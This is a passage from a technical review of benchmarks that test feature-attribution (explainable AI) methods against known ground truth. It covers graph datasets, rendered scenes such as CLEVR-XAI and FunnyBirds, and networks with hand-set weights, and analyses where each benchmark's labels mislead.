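SubgraphX had the highest overlap in both cases, while GNNExplainer scored below random on the houses. All the overlaps are low, partly because the selection is fixed at 25% of the nodes. In a third dataset, on molecules that cause mutations, the average molecule has 29 atoms, so the selection contains about seven. If the correct explanation is a nitro group, which has three atoms, the highest possible score is 3/7, or 0.43. No method scored above 0.09 on this dataset.

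SubgraphX selects only connected pieces of a graph, which may also help it when the label is a house or a benzene ring. In a fourth dataset, the label combines a fluoride atom with a carbonyl group, and the two can be far apart in the molecule. SubgraphX's overlap there dropped to 0.01, against 0.09 for random selection. Grad-CAM did just as badly without this restriction, so the restriction can't be the whole explanation.

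On benzene, Integrated Gradients had the worst overlap but the best score on output change, while SubgraphX had the best overlap but matched random selection on output change. This could be because the network detects benzene from something other than the ring's six atoms, or because it responds unpredictably to partly blanked molecules.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found much better agreement. It scored explanations by whether removing the parts of the graph they identify changes the prediction and whether keeping only those parts preserves it. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a mutagenicity dataset, the ranking of methods by this score correlated strongly with their ranking by the planted label. The label can therefore be good enough to rank some methods even if the network doesn't use all of it.

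### Patterns that a network can detect

Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, dealt with the last of the five faults by choosing labels that a message-passing network can distinguish. They looked for patterns in real molecules instead of planting them. Every atom starts with a colour for its element, and in each round it gets a new colour based on its neighbours' colours. A sufficiently expressive message-passing network can tell the surroundings of two atoms apart exactly when the atoms have different colours.

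The next step is to find a colour that is much more common in one class than in the other, and to discard every molecule in class 1 that lacks it and every molecule in the other class that has it. The label marks the surroundings that produced the colour. The collection, OpenGraphXAI, has 15 datasets, and the code can generate over 2,000 more. All the networks reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 0.92 on validation data.

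CAM had the highest AUROC on 13 of the 15 datasets. A statistical test on the methods' average ranks could not distinguish Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer or plain gradients from random scores. Yet plain gradients had an AUROC of 0.25 or lower on eight of the ten datasets with a pattern in only one class, well below the 0.5 expected from random scores. On those eight datasets, the gradients were consistently smaller on the labelled atoms than on the others. One of the eight had an AUROC of 0.018, so reversing the ranking would have produced 0.98.

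The other five datasets have a different pattern for each class, but the scores suggest that default classes are still a problem. In one dataset, CAM scored 0.94 on one class and 0.64 on the other, although the two patterns were the same size. In another, the scores were 0.70 and 0.99. We would expect such gaps if the network detected only one pattern and assigned every molecule without it to the other class. The marked atoms may also still differ from the ones the network uses. Discarding molecules ensures that the pattern predicts the class, but other patterns may predict it too, and the network may need only a few of the marked atoms.

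### A network that must use the labelled edges

*A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) sets a network's weights by hand so that each node takes the majority class of its neighbours. Because the network isn't trained, there is no need to work out what it has learned.

Suppose a node has three neighbours of class A and one of class B. The network subtracts 1 from 3 and converts the difference of 2 into a probability of 0.88 for A. Removing one A edge lowers the probability to 0.73, so the predicted class is still A. Removing two produces a tie at 0.5. Nerini and colleagues call an edge important if it belongs to a set whose removal lowers the probability to 0.5 or below, as long as removing a smaller part of the set would not. Any two A edges form such a set, so all three are important, and the B edge is not. The definition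 correctly handles redundant evidence, which a test that removes one edge at a time would miss because no single removal changes the class.

They ran two rounds of this procedure on citation networks and measured how well each method separated important edges from unimportant ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect score is 100%. On two sparse networks, Cora and PubMed, all four methods scored above 90%. On the larger and denser ArXiv network, LRP scored 98%, GNNExplainer 95%, Integrated Gradients 92% and Deconvolution 66%.

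In many of the errors, a method correctly gave no credit to the edge from a neighbour B to the target, but still gave credit to edges leading into B, whose messages can reach the target only through B. Nerini and colleagues corrected this by lowering the scores of edges that feed into an unimportant one, which raised Deconvolution to 96% on ArXiv and Integrated Gradients to 97%. The correction doesn't use the label, so it could be tried on trained networks. LRP and Deconvolution also had a numerical problem in dense graphs, where many of their scores were too close to zero to rank reliably. Multiplying the network's weights by a factor below 1 largely fixed this without changing any classification.

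GNNExplainer did well here but poorly on ShapeGGen, where its edge scores overlapped with the label by 0.15, against 0.14 for random edges. Part of the difference may come from settings, since Nerini and colleagues let it adjust its weights for 10,000 steps after noticing that more steps helped. The majority rule is also simpler than most trained networks. But it is at least as likely that ShapeGGen's label marks edges that its networks did not use, in which case the low score is weak evidence against GNNExplainer.

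### Faults that are not about graphs

Four of the five faults can arise with any planted pattern. A network can recognise unmarked photographs by default, as may have happened with the absent watermarks in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The pasted dogs and their bamboo forests were redundant evidence, and the edge filters that beat attribution methods on XAI-TRIS were a trivial explanation. Any classifier can also be too inaccurate for its label to apply.

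The fifth fault takes a special form in graphs. When all nodes have the same features, a message-passing network can fail to distinguish graphs that look clearly different when drawn, such as one ring of six nodes and two separate triangles. Image networks also have limits on what they can detect, but they can usually distinguish visibly different shapes because pixels have fixed positions.

Images can contain a clue similar to average degree. A white square pasted onto a photograph raises the average brightness, which a network could also use. But attaching a pattern to a graph changes the number of nodes and edges as well. Randomly reassigning the class labels before planting would remove every clue in the original graph, but the extra edges from the pattern would remain.

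A benchmark can remove that clue by planting a matched pattern in the other class. A house, for example, can be matched with a pattern in which two nodes are each joined to the same three others. Both patterns have five nodes and six edges, with two nodes that have three neighbours and three that have two. If they are attached to identical bases at nodes of the same degree, the whole graphs also have the same number of edges and the same degrees. A network then has to use how the nodes are connected to tell the classes apart, though it might still need only the triangle in the house's roof.

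## Rendered scenes, and labels measured by removing parts

A renderer is software that draws an image from a description of a scene. It can also output a mask of the exact pixels each object covers, or redraw the scene with one object missing. The masks provide a data-side label. Evaluators can get a model-side label from the redrawn scenes by recording how a trained network's output changes when an object is removed.

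### Questions about shapes on a grey floor

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses object masks as ground truth. The benchmark builds on CLEVR, an artificial dataset of questions about rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each of its 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 objects. A network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and picks one of 28 answers. Since the question determines which object matters, a method can't pass by highlighting everything in the picture.

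The 39,761 simple questions each ask about one property of one object. The label marks that object or, for a weaker test, all the objects in the scene. The 100,000 complex questions involve comparisons, positions and counting, so it is less obvious which objects matter. Arras and colleagues derived four masks from the chain of steps that CLEVR uses to compute the right answer. Suppose the question is whether any other object is the same size as the shiny sphere. The steps are to find the shiny objects, keep the spheres, check that only one is left, and look for other objects of its size. The masks are then:

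- **Unique.** The sphere, because the question has to single it out.
- **Unique, first non-empty.** The sphere and the other objects of its size. Working backwards from the answer, these are the first set of objects that any step returns.
- **Union.** Every object that any step returns, which adds the remaining shiny objects.
- **All objects.** Everything except the floor.

Of the two scores, relevance mass accuracy is a new name for attribution share, and relevance rank accuracy is a new name for top-k precision with k set to the size of the mask. Both need one non-negative value per pixel, but most methods give separate values for red, green and blue. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three, along with various settings for each method, and kept whatever scored best on the benchmark itself.

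For attribution share, the best choice usually involved squaring the scores. Suppose one pixel on the target scores 3 and three pixels elsewhere score 1 each. Squaring raises the target's share from 3/6, or 0.5, to 9/12, or 0.75. The results are therefore close to a best case and aren't comparable with shares from unsquared maps.

### Finding objects and finding the right one

The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and Arras and colleagues scored the maps only for correct answers. The table shows results for nine of the methods. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the share on the target by the share on all objects. This ratio measures how well a method finds the right object, separately from how well it avoids the floor.

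| Method | Share on target | Top-k precision | Share on all objects | Target's part of the credit on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
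| DeConvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

LRP did best on the target and also led on the complex questions, with a share of 0.82 on the strictest mask. Integrated Gradients gave the floor almost no credit, but much of that result comes from its reference input. The best reference was a plain grey image close to the colour of the floor, and pixels that close to the reference get almost no credit whatever the network does. With a black reference, its share on the target was only 0.27. Among the objects, it favoured the right one about as much as the plain gradient did.

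Grad-CAM passed the check in which researchers randomise a network's weights, and Guided Backprop failed it, but Guided Backprop does better than Grad-CAM here. If Guided Backprop's maps did not depend on the question, the target would receive credit only in proportion to its size. With 3 to 10 objects of about equal size, that would be between a tenth and a third of the credit on objects. The target received 0.81, so the maps do depend on the question.

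According to Arras and colleagues, Grad-CAM fails because it averages the gradient over the whole image. A curved edge may support the answer when it belongs to the target and count against it elsewhere, and averaging cancels the two effects. This problem would be less severe in a network that only has to name the one object in a photograph.

### Does the network look at the object in question?

The benchmark assumes that a network that answers correctly relies mostly on the object the question is about. Arras and colleagues tested this with questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself, while its shape may also be visible in its shadow. The share of LRP's attribution that fell on the target was 0.87 for colour questions and 0.85 for all simple questions, and the other methods' shares also changed little. Arras and colleagues concluded that the network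 focuses on the target whatever the question.

This check is weak because it relies on the methods being tested. A network may also be right to use parts of the image outside the object. A small object near the camera can look as large as a big one far away, so comparing it with its neighbours helps to judge its size. The network in this benchmark, a Relation Network, processes the image's locations in pairs, which suits such comparisons. If it does use the neighbours, an attribution that gives them some credit is correct, but the label would count it as a mistake.

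The same doubt applies to the finding that LRP's share on the target rose to 0.90 when the network was almost certain of its answer. The network may rely on several objects when it is less certain, as Arras and colleagues suggest, or LRP may work better on easy questions. Redrawing the scene without one of the neighbouring objects and checking whether the output changes would help show which explanation is right.

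### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, built their benchmark around such redrawing. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which a renderer attaches to a plain body. These parts allow 2,592 birds, and they chose 50 at random as classes. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

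To measure a part's importance, they render the bird without it and record how far the network's output for the bird's class falls. The renderer fills the gap with whatever was behind the part, so no grey patch appears. They removed zero to five random parts from the birds in half of the training images, so that the network's training would cover incomplete birds. When an incomplete bird fits several classes, its training label gives each of them the same probability.

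Suppose the output for a complete bird is 10. The table gives the output without each part and the total attribution that a method assigns to that part's pixels.

| Part removed | Output | Drop | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Wings | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Beak | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Feet | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Eyes | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The attribution swaps the tail with the wings and the feet with the eyes in its ranking. The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.8. The single-deletion score is ½ + ½ × the average correlation, which gives 0.9 for this bird. A random map scores 0.5 on average. The score depends only on the order of the parts, so swapping two that hardly matter lowers it as much as swapping the two most important ones.

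FunnyBirds also has five other tests of an explanation. Four of them require a list of important parts, which consists of all parts above a threshold:

- The preservation check keeps only the listed parts, and the predicted class should stay the same.
- The deletion check removes the listed parts, and the class should change.
- The controlled data check compares the list with sets of parts that are sufficient to identify the class. This is a data-side label.
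- Distractibility penalises listing parts or background objects whose removal lowers the output by less than 5%.
- Target sensitivity, which uses the attribution scores themselves, asks for explanations of two other classes, each sharing two different parts with the bird. Each explanation should favour the parts that its own class shares.

### How the methods compared

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table lists the single-deletion score followed by target sensitivity for four methods on three standard networks. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the output was high.

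| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75, 0.93 | 0.55, 0.78 | 0.70, 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73, 0.83 | 0.56, 0.61 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.92 | 0.59, 0.98 | 0.65, 0.91 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.80 | 0.51, 0.67 |

Most methods were good at finding important parts but poor at ranking them. On ResNet-50, the best single-deletion score in the table is 0.59, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.18. Retraining a network changed this score by up to 0.03, so the order of the methods on ResNet-50 is uncertain. Hesse and colleagues leave open whether the methods fail or a map of scores is too simple a description of the network.

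The overall scores, which average completeness, correctness and contrastivity, can be misleading. LIME's is only about 0.3 because it has a zero in two of the three categories. Those zeros come from how Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output, not from mistakes in it. They used it as a mask that only marks pixels as important or unimportant, so the pixels couldn't be ranked, although LIME does compute a numerical weight for each region.

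Another error was harder to notice than a score of zero. ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its patches with patches from the training data, had a single-deletion score of 0.24, the lowest of any method that received one. A score that far below 0.5 means the explanation tended to reverse the true order. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found a mistake in the published code. Correcting it raised the score to 0.75, just below the 0.76 of BagNet, the overall winner.

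Opłatek and colleagues also replaced the rectangles the benchmark had drawn around ProtoPNet's important patches with the network's more precise similarity maps. In one example, a rectangle covered nearly the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333 instead of the correct 0. The similarity maps raised the single-deletion score further, to 0.83, but lowered the preservation check score from 0.91 to 0.84, because large rectangles rarely leave out a part that matters.

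### A bird can spare one part

Hesse and colleagues state that the single-deletion score assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. If two parts are redundant, removing only one changes the output little, as in the OR example. Suppose the network outputs 2 if the beak is present, plus 6 if the tail, the wings or both are present, and ignores the eyes and feet.

| Part | Drop when removed alone | Shapley value |
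|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2 | 2 |
| Tail | 0 | 3 |
| Wings | 0 | 3 |
| Eyes | 0 | 0 |
| Feet | 0 | 0 |

Removing the tail and wings together would lower the output by 6, but the measured label for each is zero, the same as for the eyes. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0. An attribution that returned perfect Shapley values would therefore get a single-deletion score of 0.5, the same as a random map, while one that credited only the beak would get 1.0. The preservation check could expose the beak-only map, because a bird with only a beak has an output of 2 instead of 8.

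Redundancy is common in FunnyBirds because the 50 classes are a small selection from 2,592 possible birds. Each bird has only 21 possible neighbours that differ from it in a single part. If the classes were selected at random, we would expect about two thirds of them to have no such neighbour among the other 49. Removing any one part from a bird in these classes leaves four that still identify its class with certainty, going by the training labels. The raw output that the benchmark measures can still fall, since many different raw outputs correspond to a probability near 100%. The measured ranking of parts may therefore have little to do with which parts the network needs to classify the bird.

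Fixing this would take little computation, because five parts have only 32 combinations. All of them occur in training, so an evaluator could render every one and calculate exact Shapley values or list all the minimal sets of parts that keep the prediction. Shapley values would not be the only possible right answer, but they would give credit to redundant parts.

BagNet classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results. When the effects of parts add up, the drop from removing a part equals its Shapley value, so the single-deletion label is correct. BagNet may therefore score well partly because the label assumes additive effects, and not only because its maps are better.

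### Deleting patches of photographs

In 2024 the same team used measured labels on real photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024). They divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and recorded how much a network's output dropped when they blanked one patch at a time. To get the network used to blank patches, they first trained it further on photographs, half of which had one random patch missing. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, but the extra training produced a slightly different network from the one people use.

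Of the methods that work on any network, a variant of Integrated Gradients did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 between the drops and the attributions. On the FunnyBirds scale that would be about 0.63. BagNet reached 0.80. With 64 smaller patches instead of 16, most methods fell to between 0 and 0.06.

Scores also fell as networks got deeper, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, and more accurate networks tended to have lower scores. Hesse and colleagues see this as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But deeper networks may combine patches in more complicated ways, which removing one patch at a time captures less well. Scores could then fall because the labels get worse, even if the maps do not. Neighbouring patches of the same dog are often redundant, but 16 patches have 65,536 combinations, too many to test for every photograph. Hesse and colleagues reply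 that any explanation simplifies the network and that no single degree of simplification is correct.

### From birds to outlines and tables

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds approach to three other kinds of data:

- **Silhouettes.** They turned each bird into a white shape on black. Three classes differed from others only in colour, so 47 remained. Removing a part sets its pixels to black.
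- **Time series.** They traced the silhouette's outline and recorded each point's distance from the centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 numbers. To remove a part, they removed it from the picture and traced the outline again.
- **Tables.** Each row has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of one hundredth. The class is 1 if 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) is above 0.6. The intervention lowers one feature by a single step.

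When pictures are converted to series, removing a part can shift the points that follow it. If the tail takes up 200 points of the outline and only 40 points cross the gap it leaves, every later point moves 160 places earlier. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that each place in the series refers to the same place on the bird. This keeps the distances comparable but doesn't prevent the shift, so the shift may affect the model's output as well as the missing tail. A part that lies inside the outline gets an importance of zero because removing it leaves the series unchanged.

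Three scores are used to compare attributions with labels. Similarity (SIM) scales each map to add up to 1, then sums the smaller of the two values at every feature, so identical maps score 1. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly the attribution predicts the label and is 0 for a perfect match. The third score, which was not used for tables, is a version of AUROC that draws its comparison pixels at random.

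The nine methods include LORE, which learns simple rules from artificial examples near the input, and two versions of T-SHAP, which applies SHAP to segments of a time series. The table gives SIM, with a dash where a method was not tested on that kind of data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
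| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

On silhouettes, the three gradient-based methods must have done very well on some birds and very badly on others, because the standard deviation of their scores is about 0.43. That is close to the highest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 1.21 for KernelSHAP's SIM, which is impossible for scores in that range.

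LIME had the lowest SIM on silhouettes but the highest AUROC, 0.93, compared with about 0.5 for the gradient. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to LIME's first step, which divides the image into regions and so separates the bird from the background. LIME could find the bird but not the parts that mattered. A map that copied the silhouette would also separate the bird from the background.

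The label for silhouettes also gives every pixel of a part the full drop, so larger parts get more weight when SIM compares maps pixel by pixel. Suppose that removing a tail of 900 pixels lowers the output as much as removing a beak of 100 pixels. After scaling, the tail has 90% of the label and the beak 10%. An attribution that correctly splits credit evenly between the two parts can score at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. FunnyBirds avoids this by adding up the attribution within each part before comparing.

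### A step of one hundredth

The gradient's result on tables is near-perfect largely because the intervention is a step of only one hundredth. A step that small is close to the tiny change that defines a gradient, so the label is close to the gradient divided by 100, and the factor of 100 does not affect SIM.

The table gives each feature's share of the total when the model's output is the weighted sum of sines and the input is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1). It shows how much the shares depend on the step size.

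| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from lowering the feature by 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Label from setting the feature to 0 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP (reference 0) | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

With the small step, the gradient has a SIM of 0.99 and Integrated Gradients has 0.50. If we set features to zero instead, Integrated Gradients and SHAP score a perfect 1 and the gradient scores 0.49. Turning the sum into a probability would multiply all three gradients by the same factor and leave their shares unchanged, so the trained network should behave similarly.

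Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose the small step for good reasons. It needs no reference value, and the altered row could always occur in the data. The label correctly measures what would happen if a feature were slightly lower. But Integrated Gradients and SHAP measure something else, so their lower scores aren't evidence that they describe the network wrongly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that different methods suit different kinds of data, but they also changed the intervention, from removing a whole part in pictures to taking a tiny step in tables. Only LIME and KernelSHAP were included in all three comparisons.

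The same dependence affects every label in this section that comes from an intervention. A method that removed each part of a bird and reported the resulting drop in the model's output would score perfectly by construction. FunnyBirds therefore tests how well a method predicts the effect of one particular intervention. This isn't circular, because ordinary users have no renderer and need methods that work without one.

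### Does it matter if the model is weak?

The networks for silhouettes and tables had F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.98, but the time-series model scored only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the low score does not affect their evaluation, because the intervention measures what each model does, whether or not its predictions are correct. In principle they are right, since someone debugging a poor classifier would also want to know which features its outputs depend on. A data-side label would be much less reliable here, because a weak model may not use the features that define the class.

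In practice, a weak model can still make the measured label noisier. Suppose removing each of three parts lowers one model's output by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another's by 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. After scaling, both labels are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but the second model barely reacts to any of the parts, and its drops may be accidents of training. A model that is often unsure of the class is more likely to produce such labels, and no attribution method could be expected to match them.

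RISE's lead on time series therefore rests on weaker evidence than the other comparisons. A simple check would be to repeat the comparison using only series in which removing some part changes the output substantially. Another would be to retrain the model with a different random seed. If the measured importance of the parts changed a lot while the F1 score stayed at 0.63, the labels would reflect accidents of one training run, and a method's score on them would be weak evidence of how well it would do on the next model.

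## Models and data whose arithmetic is known

Some researchers set every weight themselves, as Nerini and colleagues did for graphs, so that the model doesn't depend on how training happens to turn out. Others train a model but draw the data from a known distribution, so they can calculate quantities that they could only estimate with real data.

### Why not train the network?

Many benchmark designers treat high accuracy as evidence that a network uses the planted features. Domeniconi and colleagues, for example, reason that networks with about 99% accuracy on their coloured shapes must rely on the shapes rather than the background. But even a network that relies on the shapes might recognise a square by its corners alone. Zhang and colleagues connect this problem to what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models can use different information.

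Their own example is the network that ignored the objects in the centre of the image. They trained it on only two pictures, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. When they showed it the objects separately, it classified both edge objects correctly but did no better than chance on the central ones. Any difference between two training pictures is enough to tell the classes apart, so the example shows that a network can ignore a labelled object but not how often this happens.

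Training also makes low scores hard to interpret. In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) trained networks on tables of 1,000 rows. In four of their five datasets, two to six features determined the class, and they added random features for a total of up to 2,048 columns. They concluded that attribution methods for neural networks are "still far from being reliable" at finding the few useful features. But a network trained on more columns than rows can easily memorise noise, and an attribution that credits the noise would then be correct about that network.

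### A network that counts colours

The main network in AttributionLab classifies each image by which of four colours covers the most pixels. The background is dark grey, with red, green and blue all set to 20. Each image has four patches, one per colour, and about half of the pixels inside each patch are background grey.

The network's basic component checks whether a whole number x equals N. ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The check has two steps:

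above(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals(x, N) = ReLU(above(x, N − 1) − above(x, N))

The function above(x, i) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To check whether x is 5, the network subtracts above(x, 5) from above(x, 4). An input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0.

Three such checks detect a colour. Orange, for example, has the values (255, 127, 0), so its detector is

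ReLU(equals(r, 255) + equals(g, 127) + equals(b, 0) − 2)

An orange pixel gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a pixel that matches only two of the values gives 0. Later layers add up the detections, so each colour's score is the number of pixels of that colour. A final step called softmax converts the four scores into probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues label every pixel of the winning colour +1, every pixel of the other three colours −1, and the background 0. We can check these labels by removing one pixel at a time. If the colours have 10, 9, 5 and 2 pixels, the first colour has a probability of 0.727.

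| Colour that loses a pixel | Label of that pixel | Change in the winner's score | Change in the winner's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 pixels) | +1 | −1 | −0.232 |
| Second (9 pixels) | −1 | 0 | +0.148 |
| Third (5 pixels) | −1 | 0 | +0.002 |
| Fourth (2 pixels) | −1 | 0 | +0.0001 |

The labels don't exactly match either column. The winning colour's score doesn't depend on the other colours, while its probability depends on some of them much more than others. The labels have the correct signs for the probability, but every coloured pixel matters equally only when each is measured by its effect on its own colour's score. Even in a network with hand-set weights, someone has to decide which output to explain and how to measure importance.

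### Which methods failed, and why

Zhang and colleagues measured each map's attribution share and how much of the label it recovered, then combined the two into an F1 score. A method failed if its score was below 0.5.

- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the coloured pixels but often got their signs wrong. It passed only when the score ignored signs.
- LIME's result depended on the software that divided the image into regions. It failed with one of three segmentation programs and passed with the other two.
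- Integrated Gradients failed with a black reference input and passed with a grey one that matched the background. The same was true of occlusion, which covers one small window at a time and records the change in output.
- Grad-CAM passed on the winning colour's pixels, against a label that Zhang and colleagues had blurred to suit its coarse maps.

DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to pixels of the same colour, although those pixels are interchangeable, so its mistakes are hard to explain by problems with the label. However, the black reference it used may have contributed to them.

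This network responds very differently to black and dark grey, although they look almost the same. Zhang and colleagues gave it extra channels that switch on for any colour other than the background and the four it counts, and that feed into the count through random connections. These channels imitate a trained network's unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. For this network, an all-black image is therefore full of an unfamiliar colour rather than blank.

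With a black reference, Integrated Gradients may correctly assign some attribution to the grey background, because changing a pixel from black to grey switches off the extra channels and alters the output. With a grey reference, the background can't receive any attribution, much like the grey floor in CLEVR-XAI. The test therefore measures the choice of reference as much as the method. It is still a useful warning, because someone explaining a trained network can't look up which colour the network treats as empty.

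Zhang and colleagues also used the extra channels to evaluate removal tests. They ranked eight attribution methods by F1 score and by each of three removal tests. The rank correlations between the F1 ranking and the three removal tests were 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65 with the extra channels, and 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81 without them. This supports the objection that removal tests do not separate importance from unfamiliarity, although eight methods are too few to estimate the correlations precisely.

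### One behaviour at a time

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, borrow an idea from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small part of a program. Each of their tests on tables pairs a small hand-set network with data that isolate one behaviour. Two of the tests involve a number x and a switch c that is 0 or 1:

- **Cancellation.** The switch turns off the effect of x. For example, a normal temperature suggests that a patient is at low risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.
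- **Interaction.** The switch changes the weight of x. For example, the importance of a person's salary for a credit score may depend on whether the person is old or young.

In the cancellation test, the output is 3x when c is 0 and 0 when c is 1. In the interaction test, the output is x when c is 0 and 3x when c is 1. If x = 2 and c = 1, the output is therefore 0 in the cancellation test and 6 in the interaction test. Lee and colleagues obtain the label by setting the two features to zero one after the other and recording how much the output changes each time.

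The cancellation test removes c first, which raises the output from 0 to 6, so c gets −6. Removing x then lowers the output to 0, so x gets 6. The interaction test removes x first, which lowers the output from 6 to 0, so x gets 6. Removing c then changes nothing, so c gets 0. The table shows the labels for both orders, with the value for x first.

| | Cancellation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Label in XAI-Units | 6, −6 | 6, 0 |
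| Label if we remove the features in the other order | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |
| Shapley value | 3, −3 | 4, 2 |
| Gradient × input | 0, 0 | 6, 0 |

The Shapley value averages the two orders, so it can't match either label. Gradient times input gives zeros for cancellation because a network such as ReLU(3x − 100c) is flat when c is 1. The next table gives the mean squared error that Lee and colleagues measured for the hand-set networks and for ordinary networks trained on the same data.

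| Method | Cancellation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.175, 0.108 | 0.000, 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175, 0.060 | 0.000, 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055, 0.068 | 0.073, 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470, 0.574 | 0.128, 0.131 |
| LIME (linear regression) | 0.179, 0.253 | 0.099, 0.104 |

On the hand-set networks, Shapley sampling did best on the cancellation test and the gradient methods did best on the interaction test. Both results depend on the order in which features are removed. If we reversed the order in both tests, the gradient methods would be exactly right about cancellation and Shapley values would be closer to the label for interaction. A developer might prefer the published order for cancellation because it reveals the conflict between the two features, but that is a choice about what an explanation should show and can't be derived from the network's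 weights.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression, so its results should have been close to those of Shapley sampling, but its errors were larger. Too few samples is a more likely cause than the linear approximation that Lee and colleagues blame, because with enough samples the regression returns exact Shapley values even for a non-linear model.

In the other tests, every method did well on a plain weighted sum. Integrated Gradients was exactly right on logical AND and OR, while gradient times input failed badly on OR. Another test covers features that matter because they are zero, such as a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues want methods to give such features credit, but their published formula measures the effect of setting a feature to zero, which changes nothing if the feature is already zero. A method can therefore pass without giving these features any credit.

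The most convincing result came from a test in which some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class and so can't affect the probabilities. An explanation of the probabilities should give these inputs no credit, however it divides credit between features that do matter. But the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied when explaining probabilities, whereas DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended it for explaining scores. Following the inventors' recommendation reduced the error to zero.

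### Patterns in the wrong place

*Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev, 2023) describes the first version of a hand-set image classifier with a more complicated task. The network detects small patterns in a 3×3 grid and picks the class based on which patterns appear at certain positions. If a relevant pattern also appeared in another cell, Grad-CAM highlighted every copy, although later layers ignored the copies in the wrong cells. Grad-CAM can't separate the copies because it applies a single weight to the whole grid of detections for each pattern.

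*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented in August 2026, extended the approach to vision transformers. It too found that some methods highlight every copy of a pattern when only some copies affect the output.

### Two sets of true Shapley values

With real data, evaluators can only estimate conditional Shapley values, because few rows share the same feature values. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released XAI-BENCH, a library that draws features from known distributions, such as correlated Gaussians. Evaluators still train the model, but can calculate the distribution of the missing features given the known ones.

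In this example, two standard normal features, x₁ and x₂, have correlation ρ. If we know only x₂, the expected value of x₁ is ρx₂. The model is 2x₁ + x₂ and the row is (1, 3), so the output is 5. The table gives the expected output with ρ = 0.8, first by the conditional rule and then by filling in missing features independently.

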